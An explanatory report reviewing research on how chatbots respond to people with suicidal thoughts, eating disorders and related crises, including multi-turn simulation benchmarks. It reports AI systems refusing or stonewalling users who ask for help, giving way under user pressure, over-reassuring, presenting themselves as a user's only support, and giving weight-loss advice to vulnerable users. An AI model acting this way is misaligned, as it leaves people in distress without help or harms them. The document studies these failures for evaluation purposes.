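A test that rewards caution can't detect when a chatbot leaves someone without help. In the study by Cantor and colleagues, Grok's app gave no direct answer in 100 attempts when the user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. It also gave none when the user asked what to recommend to someone else with such thoughts, and it answered a request for good online resources only 53 times out of 100. The same Grok model answered the first two requests every time through the developer interface, so something in the app was probably blocking direct answers. The paper's examples of indirect replies to these requests name a suicide prevention organisation but open with a refusal to help.

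GPT-4o mini often did something similar in *Between Help and Harm*. Many of its replies to suicidal users were variations on "I can't provide the help you need", followed by general encouragement to see a professional. About 27 per cent of its replies to messages about suicidal thoughts scored in the middle of the scale, mostly for this reason. GPT-5 nano, a newer model from the same company, more often gave users specific crisis resources and simple ways to steady themselves.

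In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in up to 7.5 per cent of attempts, and Fable 5.1 did so in 1.7 per cent. Fable 5's blanks affected 34.2 per cent of attempts at conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide, so they were linked more to agitation than to suicide risk. Rein and colleagues reached the model through a developer service and couldn't tell whether Anthropic or an intermediary had blocked the replies. People using Claude's own app may never have seen this problem.

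The stock message can't contain a method of self-harm, works the same way every time, and doesn't depend on knowing anything about the person receiving it. Someone in immediate danger needs a phone number more than a thoughtful paragraph. But many people who confide in a chatbot are not in immediate danger, and users' accounts suggest that a number alone often doesn't lead to a call. For someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time, a refusal may also confirm the fear that nobody wants to hear about them.

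Companies don't have to choose between refusing dangerous questions and helping people who ask for support. Claude's app gave no direct answers to the very-high-risk questions in 600 attempts, yet it answered both requests for advice about suicidal thoughts every time. ChatGPT's app came close to the same result. (Both still answered many of the high-risk questions.)

### What one reply leaves out

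A clinician who hears that someone wants to die will usually ask a question before offering advice. In a test that ends after one reply, asking a good question and waiting looks incomplete, while a long reply that covers everything does well. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply in DistressBench was 747 words, more than twice the median for all models. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably goes too far, since a safety plan needs some length, but a person in crisis may not read a reply that long.

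The lack of conversation history also limits these tests. Cantor's team switched off memory wherever it could, to keep one attempt from influencing the next. In real use, weeks of talk about a divorce could make an ambiguous question much easier to interpret, or lead the chatbot to agree that things are hopeless. Simulated conversations can test some of these effects.

Graders cannot tell what a reply would have led a real person to do. The percentages also depend on which messages each team chose to test, so they do not measure how often real users get a bad answer. If 1 per cent of test replies are harmful, the number of people affected could be large or small, depending on how many send that kind of message.

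## Tests of long conversations and why replies get worse

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A single-reply test can't detect this weakness. The post doesn't say how often this happens or how many messages it takes.

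OpenAI released some data two months later. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph from OpenAI's 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm instructions, where a turn is one message from the user plus the chatbot's reply. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable. So at least one widely used model got worse in longer conversations, and its developer reduced the problem fairly quickly. The cause is harder to identify, partly because long conversations would contain more bad replies even if the model never got worse.

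### How the risk adds up

Suppose that each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being bad. If that chance is constant, and each reply is independent of the others, then over *n* turns:

chance of at least one bad reply = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each reply had a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be about 18 per cent over 20 turns and 87 per cent over 200. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day reaches 200 turns in ten days. Longer conversations therefore increase a person's exposure to unsafe replies, even if the two-hundredth reply is as safe as the first.

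Independence is probably the less realistic of the two assumptions, since bad replies are likely to cluster. In the extreme case, every reply is bad in one conversation out of 100, and the other 99 are fine. On average, 1 per cent of replies are still bad, but the chance of getting a bad one is 1 per cent however long the conversation lasts. Real conversations presumably fall between this extreme and full independence.

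To show that a model degrades, researchers need to know how the risk per turn changes, not just the total for the whole conversation. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *The Slow Drift of Support* for a rough check. They had GPT-5.2 play 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Each conversation ended when the chatbot first crossed a boundary, for instance by promising that the user would definitely be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, or treating self-harm as reasonable.

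When the patient followed a fixed plan, 87.3 per cent of the conversations ended in a violation, at turn 9.21 on average. A constant risk of about 10 per cent per turn would produce the same total, but the average violation would come earlier, at about turn 7.3, so the risk per turn seems to have risen. But the plan told the patient to start with everyday matters and push harder later, which could explain the rise even if the length of the conversation did not itself make the replies worse.

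In another set of conversations, the patient adapted to each reply and exploited any weakness it revealed. Almost the same share ended in a violation (88 per cent), but the violation came at turn 4.64 on average. The patient's words evidently mattered more than the number of turns.

About half of these violations were excessive reassurance. This can be bad for people with anxiety disorders, who may keep seeking more, but it is far less dangerous than encouraging self-harm, which was less common. GPT-5.2 both wrote the patients' profiles, including what counted as a violation for each, and judged the replies. The team manually checked conversations for only 20 of the patients.

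### What might make later replies worse

Replies may get worse because developers do most of their safety training on short exchanges, which leaves the model unprepared for a conversation of several hundred messages. This explanation is still conjecture, though OpenAI's statement fits it. Outsiders don't know how long the training conversations are, and a proper test would need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on short or long exchanges.

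Models may also make poorer use of long inputs, a problem known as context rot. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single one. But the analysis covered performance in general, and a model that gets worse at a coding task may still mention a helpline.

There is better evidence that a bad reply, once it is part of the conversation, makes later ones worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested this. A Claude model simulated users with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or playing down symptoms. For each of the 30 combinations,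 it held three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Another Claude model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The scores rose as the conversations went on, more gradually for depression than for mania or psychosis. This is weak evidence that longer conversations make replies worse, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, and each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had provoked one, or after ten turns.

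A further, more informative experiment covered 482 cases. In each, the team replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one, then continued both the original and the edited conversation with the same chatbot. Later replies were less concerning in the edited version, by an average of about 0.4 points over the next five turns, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading. So one bad reply does seem to make the following ones worse, though the effect is small on a ten-point scale. Part of it may come from the grading, since the judge read the whole preceding conversation and could have marked a reply more harshly after seeing a bad one.

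The user's messages also affect how safe the chatbot's replies are. When the team replaced the message just before the first bad reply with a calmer version, the reply became safer.

### When the user pushes back

Sycophancy could make matters worse if a chatbot sets a sensible limit and then gives way when the user objects. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an OpenAI model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. Whenever a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the team could copy the conversation and continue each copy differently. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy, rephrased the request in another, and used emotional pressure to keep asking in a third. Because the copies were identical up to that point, comparing them isolates the effect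 of the teenager's reaction.

The scenarios also branched on how much the teenager disclosed and whether they accepted help, which produced 32,555 conversations. The team ran the scenarios without added instructions and with a "teen-aware" prompt, which included the user's age and instructions to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence. A Claude model graded the conversations on 22 criteria. The table shows how much pushback raised the failure rate, in percentage points.

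| Boundary | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | +11.9 | +4.0 |
| Giving a mental health diagnosis | +11.8 | +9.9 |
| Giving medication advice | +9.7 | +7.7 |
| Giving a medical diagnosis | +7.3 | +4.5 |

Without the prompt, failures on medication, substance misuse and diagnosing mental health conditions rose for more than 80 per cent of the chatbots. Sycophancy is a natural explanation, but repeated requests probably also contribute, because a teenager who keeps asking after being refused gives the chatbot several more chances to fail. The experiment shows that pressure leads to more failures, but not how much of the effect comes from sycophancy.

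Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the applicable criteria without the prompt and 24.9 per cent with it. Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, and each scenario had about nine versions. When they compared teenagers who accepted outside help with those who declined it, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9 per cent for those who accepted and 23.7 per cent for those who declined. These rates are probably closer to the failure rate in a single conversation.

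Without the prompt, the rate also varied among chatbots, from 14.0 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some researchers think sycophancy can worsen a user's problems as well as weaken a chatbot's limits. Dohnány and colleagues, writing in *Nature Mental Health*, propose a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's own biases reinforce each other, strengthening harmful beliefs and deepening isolation. Weilnhammer's team similarly suggests that validation and empathy can reinforce the problem that makes someone vulnerable. For instance, a chatbot may sympathise too readily with a depressed user who wants to be told that nothing will help.

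Simulations can test only half of such a loop. They can show that a chatbot becomes more agreeable as a user becomes more hopeless, but they can't show how that agreement affects real people, because a model generates the simulated user's messages. Testing that effect requires experiments with human participants, and a few researchers have run them.

### When the user turns down help

Users' own accounts suggest that people in crisis often decline a referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens next by running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of a helpline, a clinician or a trusted friend, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

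Every conversation included a referral to outside help, and in 99.7 per cent it came in the first reply. The average number of times a user refused before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and the user replied that they would rather keep talking to it. It answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked whether the user was safe, but didn't mention outside help again in that reply.

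It would be easy to rank the chatbots by persistence, but the other measurements complicate the picture.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety (% of replies after a refusal) | Asked what stood in the way of getting help (% of replies after a refusal) | Referred again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
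| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referral and hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once but always asked about safety, and in three-quarters of conversations it suggested outside help again after the change of subject. The measure of persistence can't distinguish a pause from giving up, because the refusals ended as soon as one reply contained no referral. A chatbot that used a single reply to ask a careful question would therefore count as having stopped. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems more likely to have given up, since it almost never returned to the referral.

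Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive model versions, and in each pair the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines, while in the Claude lines it had started close to zero. These results are a reason to test each new release, but they don't prove that the newer versions are less safe. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, being told to seek professional help had no detectable link with seeking it, and repeating the advice a tenth time may mainly irritate people.

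Two other results are more worrying. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80), a role that someone with nobody else to talk to might most want them to take. Only 2 per cent of the 8,818 replies with advice to get outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from getting it. Suicide-prevention training teaches laypeople to find out about such obstacles and help solve them. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or who fears that a helpline will send the police, needs a different answer from someone who thinks their problem isn't serious enough.

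All this can happen by the second reply, so it has little to do with the length of the conversation. Some of what looks like degradation in longer conversations may come from how chatbots reply when people say no, because people have more chances to say no the longer they talk.

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and it suggests that they often treat a refusal as an instruction. Mock's team examined this reasoning from nine chatbots and found cases in which the chatbot mentioned a risk but decided to skip or delay a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused. A clinician would not nag the teenager either, but would probably come back to the subject later.

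### Danger spread over many messages

Someone might mention a breakup one evening and lost sleep the next, then ask for help with a letter. None of these messages is necessarily alarming on its own. It is plausible that chatbots miss risk that is spread across messages like these, and some indirect evidence supports this.

In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52 per cent of cases, and the teen-aware prompt made no difference. In just 1 per cent of cases, the chatbots' reasoning about the teenager's opening message left out details that clinicians had marked as important. In another 30 per cent, it mentioned the detail but did not treat it as a sign of danger. After a full disclosure, the reasoning treated the detail as a safety concern in 89 per cent of cases.

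Replies often failed even when the chatbot's reasoning identified the risk. The failure rate was 66 per cent when the reasoning did not identify the risk, 58 per cent when it identified the risk but did not include every step the situation called for, and 14 per cent when it included every step. The cases with complete plans may partly have been easier, and the saved reasoning may not include everything that influenced the reply. The pattern matches DistressBench's finding that chatbots often recognise a crisis but leave out part of the response.

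The nonprofit Transluce tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations, some with users who had suicidal thoughts. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. This is closer to the problem of scattered signs, because earlier messages change how the request should be understood.

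None of these results shows that spreading the signs out makes them harder to notice. A direct test would give a chatbot the same facts in one message and across ten, then compare the replies. OpenAI evidently considers the problem real, since its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates to help ChatGPT identify subtle cues as they develop.

Memory between chats could give such signs context, but it could also preserve a mistake. If a user says on a bad night that their family doesn't care, the chatbot might store that and later repeat it as fact. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The simulation studies provide no evidence on whether memory helps or harms, since they treated each conversation as separate.

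### Judging the whole conversation

Morrin and colleagues argue that researchers should grade whole conversations and report what happens at each turn. They compare this with medical training, where examiners assess a trainee doctor on an entire interview with an actor rather than on one sentence. A grade for the last reply can't show when the replies became concerning or whether they later improved. Weilnhammer's team found that in some of its 810 conversations, the chatbot's replies became concerning after the first turn and stayed that way, while in others they became concerning and then improved. A chatbot can also contribute to harm without writing anything unsafe, if the user stays up all night talking to it and stops seeing friends.

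The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but a test can grade a whole conversation and still reduce it to a few numbers. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, use 100 invented users at different levels of suicide risk, including 10 per cent with none. They recommend running two conversations per user, with up to 30 turns each. An AI judge then answers up to 35 narrow questions about the conversation and rates it on five points:

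- whether the chatbot detects possible risk;
- whether it confirms the risk by asking;
- whether it guides the person to human care;
- whether it is supportive;
- whether it keeps to the limits of an AI.

Failing to provide crisis resources counts as having a high potential for harm, while asking rigid or repetitive safety questions, or ignoring what prevents the person from getting help, is less serious. Experienced clinicians using these criteria agreed well with one another (0.77 after correcting for chance), and the AI judges agreed with the clinicians at least as well. The ratings show which good practice was missing from a conversation but not how the risk developed from turn to turn.

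Results also depend heavily on how difficult the test is. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models under 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning settings. Each combination went through the same 200 simulated cases of up to 20 turns, covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, as well as cases with no risk. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. Models were weakest at exploring the risk, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. The average score for this was 79.9, with a range from 22.1 to 93.1.

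Extra reasoning before each reply didn't help on average. Instructions to act therapeutically also made little difference, except for a few weak models that improved a lot.

Chatbots do well on *K-Bench*, but they fail a fifth or more of the criteria in *SAFE-Teen* and cross a boundary in seven-eighths of Cheng's conversations. The tests differ in their models, users and scoring. Cheng's patients were trying to make the chatbot cross a boundary, and the conversation ended once it did. *K-Bench* describes no such effort by its simulated patients, and it averages many separate items. Some of its conversations also reached the 20-turn limit before the chatbot got to safety planning or a referral. The missing steps were counted as not applicable, so a high score doesn't mean that the chatbot would have handled them well.

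### Simulated users and real patients

All of these tests depend on a model or a script behaving like a person in distress, and the main check on this has been to ask clinicians. In Weilnhammer's audit, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges and judged 80 per cent broadly plausible or apparently genuine, and only 1 per cent clearly artificial. Belli and colleagues are cautious about such ratings because clinicians know what people say in therapy, which is not how people write to a chatbot. In early versions of *VERA-MH*, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After Belli's team instructed the simulated users to leave once the chatbot stopped being useful, many broke off in apparent frustration, which sounds more lifelike.

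Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients' language with real users' messages and found substantial overlap. But the real messages came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only the simulated patients with no risk. It can't show that a simulated suicidal patient sounds like a real one. For *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians, but no real teenagers, checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic.

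It is also easier for a simulated patient to sound right for one exchange than to behave like a real patient over weeks. A real person might go to sleep, call a sister or hide how bad things are. Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say the least, and that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. These tests stop after 10 to 40 turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

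Researchers who use simulations know these limits. Jared Moore, who had studied chatbots' replies to invented messages, told Tech Policy Press in *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* that he wanted to see how problems appeared in people's actual conversations. That led to the study of 19 users' chat logs described earlier.

Real logs have a different weakness, which is that people don't choose the length of their conversations at random. According to a summary by Stanford, after either side expressed romantic interest in those logs, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. If such conversations also contain worse replies, the cause could be the attachment rather than the length. Unlike a log, a simulation can vary the length while holding the content fixed.

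The more serious objection is that no one has shown that any of these tests predicts what happens to people. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that *K-Bench* measured agreement with a set of criteria, not help-seeking, symptoms or other clinical outcomes. The other simulation studies didn't measure these outcomes either. A chatbot that endorses self-harm in a simulation is probably more dangerous than one that doesn't. It is much less clear that a chatbot scoring 96 is safer than one scoring 90, or that recommending a helpline ten times leads more people to call it than recommending it once.

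Morrin's team proposes two ways to find out. Researchers could ask people after a short conversation how certain they feel about a belief and how strongly they want to keep talking, then track their sleep and behaviour. They could also ask patients to donate transcripts and, with consent, link these to records of hospital admissions and self-harm. Even with such records, a link between test scores and suicide attempts would be hard to detect because attempts are rare. Clinicians who assess patients themselves predict later attempts better than chance but still miss many of the people who make one.

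## Eating disorder conversations

A chatbot can safely tell most people how to lose weight, but the same answer may worsen the illness of someone with an eating disorder, and the chatbot often can't tell who has one. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about this problem. One of them, Brittany Matheson of Stanford, pointed out that a doughnut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

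People with eating disorders often don't mention the illness, and some don't believe they have one. These people may experience strict dieting as progress towards a personal goal, as Wang, Chu and colleagues explain in *Safer for Whom?* (2026). Others know they are ill but hide it, out of shame or because they don't want anyone to interfere.

A clinician can look for clues in a patient's history, tone and body language, and choose not to answer the literal question. Savannah Erwin, another of the experts, explained that when a patient asks why they need to eat so much, a clinician might respond to the uncertainty behind the question instead of arguing about food. A chatbot tends to answer the question as asked. Refusing every question about weight would treat ordinary concerns as symptoms and deny most users useful information.

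### Seven kinds of harm

Winecoff and Klyman sorted the experts' concerns into seven kinds of harm, then asked the experts to check the result.

| Kind of harm | General example | Why it could hurt a vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|
| General diet and health advice | A standard weight-loss plan | A person with anorexia may treat it as a set of rules |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Help with extreme restriction or purging | The illness may progress faster |
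| Helping to conceal symptoms | Advice on keeping the illness from parents | Families and doctors notice later |
| "Thinspiration" | Images or text that present extreme thinness as an ideal | The user may aim for an ever lower weight |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Agreeing that the user is a failure | The user may brood more and feel worse |
| Excessive focus on the body | A relaxation exercise that dwells on the stomach | Many patients already fixate on body parts they dislike |
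| Narrow views of eating disorders | Describing them as an illness of thin, young, white women | Other people may not recognise their own symptoms |

Safety tests have mostly checked for replies that openly promote disordered eating or self-harm. An early benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a category for eating disorders but excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are known risk factors. Such a test would miss several of the harms in the table.

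The categories overlap, and one can lead to another. Someone might ask a sincere question about nutrition, feel worse after reading the answer, and then ask for something more extreme, whether in one conversation or over several weeks.

The taxonomy is a set of expert judgements about what could go wrong, and Winecoff and Klyman did not measure how often these problems occur. They began recruiting among their own contacts and chose professional and advocacy experts over patients, partly because discussing such conversations could upset someone who was ill. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm, so the taxonomy can't be used to decide when a chatbot should give it.

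### How replies change with the user

Wang and colleagues turned the taxonomy into a test using 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum, which they describe as a pro-anorexia community. Many of the questions contained the forum's slang. They put the questions to three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and the much larger GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

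Each model answered every question once without a user profile and 16 times with a short invented one, written like a social media bio, placed before the question. Each profile gave two of three details: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and low or high body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). About 70 per cent also mentioned an eating disorder, for instance by describing the user as relapsing. Because the question stayed the same, the team could compare replies to users who differed in only one respect.

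A Claude model rated the replies on each of the seven harms, giving 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The safety score is the total as a percentage of the maximum of 14, so lowering one harm from high to low risk adds about 14 percentage points. With profiles, the average scores were 82.8 for GLM, 79.5 for Gemma and 67.7 for Qwen.

| Comparison | Difference in safety score (percentage points) |
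|---|---|
| Any profile, compared with none | 6 to 8 higher |
| Eating disorder mentioned | 10 to 14 higher |
| Low BMI, compared with high | About 15 higher for Gemma and GLM, 25 for Qwen |
| Female, compared with male | Generally less than 5 higher |
| White, compared with Black or Asian | Generally less than 5 higher |
| Black, compared with Asian | No significant difference |

High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models were given only the question, without a user profile, even though the questions came from an eating disorder forum. The average profile improved the score by much less than an explicit mention of an eating disorder did. Since most profiles included such a mention, the profiles without one must have helped little, if at all. The models seem to give safer answers when users say they have an eating disorder, which many users won't do.

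Wang and colleagues interpret the differences by BMI, gender and race as signs of a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, white women. The gender and race gaps are small but go in the same direction in all three models. The BMI gap is harder to interpret because the low-BMI profiles described someone who was already underweight and wanted to weigh less, so some extra caution was appropriate. The study can't show how much of the gap is reasonable caution and how much is bias.

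A chatbot that is not cautious enough with heavier users could still do serious harm, because people who are not thin can have severe restrictive eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, an activist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that encouragement to lose weight had allowed her to "go undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years and then almost die".

The models did best at not helping users conceal symptoms, and worst on general advice and encouraging disordered behaviour. Only 0.04 per cent of replies were outright refusals. When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, scores improved for every harm except narrow views, where they fell. The scoring may explain part of that fall, because the best rating required a reply to state that eating disorders affect all kinds of people, which is hard to fit into a 150-word answer about something else.

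A clinician also rated the replies to 30 of the questions asked without a profile. The clinician and the Claude model gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time. Claude was more lenient in 18 per cent of cases and stricter in 7 per cent, so the published scores may be too high. However, the clinician did not see the questions, and the criteria depend partly on what the user revealed. The test covered only first replies from three downloadable models, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might do better or worse.

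In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) sent 11,712 invented prompts to three small, older models, separately varying what the user revealed and what the user asked for. A clinician on the team read 268 of the replies and rated up to about 30 per cent unsafe when the request was neutral, and 68.2 per cent unsafe in risky contexts. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that disclosure makes replies safer, because some of the risky prompts asked for things that clinicians think a chatbot should never provide to such a user. A model could therefore become more careful and still fail more often.

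Nearly all the replies that did what the user asked also contained "food noise", meaning language that might encourage persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the team's word lists included common healthy foods and cooking methods, which almost any recipe contains.

Models from better-known families have also given harmful replies to real posts. *Generative AI for eating disorders* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral models on 3,634 posts from Reddit's eating disorder communities. Clinicians reviewed 100 of the replies and found harmful content from every model, including replies that reinforced disordered behaviour or favoured weight loss. This sample shows that the problem occurs but is too small to rank the four models reliably.

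Young users are a particular concern, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test used supposed 13-year-olds. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025), researchers posed as ten children aged 10 to 15 and questioned ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude Instant in the winter of 2023–24. Both chatbots discouraged rapid weight loss and suggested talking to a trusted adult. But they didn't ask for more information, and they often brought ordinary health advice back to eating. One reply recommended enough sleep because tiredness "can lead to poor food choices". Both models are long out of date, but the newer ones in Wang's test also did poorly on general advice.

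### Evidence of benefit

*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) reports that most people with eating disorders never receive a diagnosis or treatment, and that there are far too few trained clinicians. Chatbots might help people who get no care. The review describes a study in which three general-purpose chatbots were 88 to 92 per cent accurate on 20 questions that parents of teenagers with anorexia commonly ask.

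ChatGPT also did well on information about bulimia. *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa* (Vuraloğlu, Malas and Malas, 2026) tested GPT-4o in July 2025 with 32 scenarios in Turkish, based on a standard questionnaire about bulimia symptoms. A psychiatrist and a psychologist rated the replies from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 5.00 for information, 4.31 for feedback that helps people assess their situation, 4.28 for emotional support and 1.97 for practical support.

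Practical support meant tangible help, such as money or access to services, so a chatbot was bound to score poorly. The perfect score for information is more useful, but it shows only that the replies matched psychiatric definitions. No patients took part, so the score doesn't show whether the replies helped anyone. The user in the published example began by saying she had bulimia, which made the chatbot's task much easier.

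The only practical help the raters found was a daily meal plan. Regular meals are a normal part of treatment for bulimia, and ChatGPT advised the user to adapt the plan with a professional. But under Wang's criteria, a reply gets the best rating for diet advice only if it declines to give a personalised plan, so experts could rate the same reply as helpful in one study and risky in another.

Chatbots can be very good at recognising eating disorders when that is their task. Linardon reports a study in which he and his colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written description of a patient with a restrictive eating disorder, varying the patient's weight. ChatGPT recognised an eating disorder in 90 to 100 per cent of its replies, compared with 16 to 47 per cent of clinicians' answers, and always recommended specialist treatment.

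Differences in the prompts may explain why this result differs from Wang's findings. ChatGPT received a full case description and a request to identify the problem, while Wang's models received a question about something else and had to detect the problem without being asked. GPT-4o mini also did better with suicidal messages when asked to identify the problem than when it had to detect it unasked. In the test of indirect requests, no chatbot recommended a psychiatrist in response to hints of an eating disorder.

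### Purpose-built chatbots and the Tessa episode

The better evidence on outcomes comes from purpose-built chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of ED ESSI, a rule-based chatbot that delivers a single session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. According to a summary by Vuraloğlu and colleagues, ED ESSI improved eating disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety.

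Linardon also describes a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot. Weight concerns fell over eight weeks compared with a waiting-list group, but the participants recruited for eating problems were at high risk and did not yet have an established disorder. Neither trial can show how ChatGPT affects someone with anorexia.

Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025), in *From Skepticism to Support*, argue that specialised chatbots can help people at risk, whereas general-purpose ones often produce harmful replies to prompts about eating disorders. The trials support the first claim, and the tests of replies support the second. However, the field is small, and these sources are less independent than they look, because Fitzsimmons-Craft was also one of the 15 experts behind the taxonomy and is an author of *Safer for Whom?*.

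Purpose-built chatbots can also give harmful advice. In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. According to KFF Health News, NEDA planned to offer Tessa in its place, a chatbot that eating disorder experts had designed with NEDA funding. When Maxwell tried Tessa, it gave her tips on losing weight. She told Michigan Public (2023) that the advice "might sound benign to the general listener", but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. She posted about it on social media, and on 30 May NEDA announced that it was disabling Tessa indefinitely.

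Winecoff and Klyman report that, according to NEDA, Tessa was supposed to choose from prewritten replies. The technology provider had replaced this system, without telling NEDA, with a generative model that could write its own replies. After this change, the experts' design could no longer protect users.

### What happens to real users

Researchers know very little about how people with eating disorders fare when they use general-purpose chatbots. Linardon cites a survey in which one-sixth of community participants had used such chatbots for education or self-help about eating disorders. In the same survey, according to *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research*, 59 per cent of eating disorder clinicians used AI tools, mostly for administration, but fewer than a third believed AI would significantly improve their clients' outcomes.

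The closest look at real conversations comes from a ten-day trial in which 26 adults with eating disorders used WellnessBot, a chatbot that researchers built on a large language model. Participants' symptoms fell, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot was the reason. Participants valued having somewhere to talk without judgement. However, Winecoff and Klyman recount that WellnessBot sometimes supported dieting or drew attention to weight, and that participants trusted it highly, which may have made them less likely to question bad advice.

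Most accounts from clinicians are warnings. Two experts in the taxonomy study feared that teenagers would use chatbots to hide disordered eating from their parents. Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (2026) reports psychologists' concern about children who use a chatbot as a "secret eating disorder coach". The centre sells treatment and does not indicate how common this is.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes two studies, in Mexico and Pakistan, that linked generative AI to lower body satisfaction among young people. One looked at general use of generative AI and the other at exposure to AI-generated content, so neither examined conversations about eating separately. Young people who already dislike their bodies may also seek out such content.

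Linardon's review includes no study that followed people with eating disorders who used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to see whether they got better or worse. The harmful replies in these tests are a good reason for caution, but nobody has measured how many people have acted on one.

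## Conversations about alcohol and other drugs

Questions about drugs raise much the same problem as questions about dieting, but a wrong answer can kill someone within hours. A chatbot that refuses to discuss drug use may leave a person who is going to take something anyway without basic safety information, while one that answers may encourage them or get the facts wrong.

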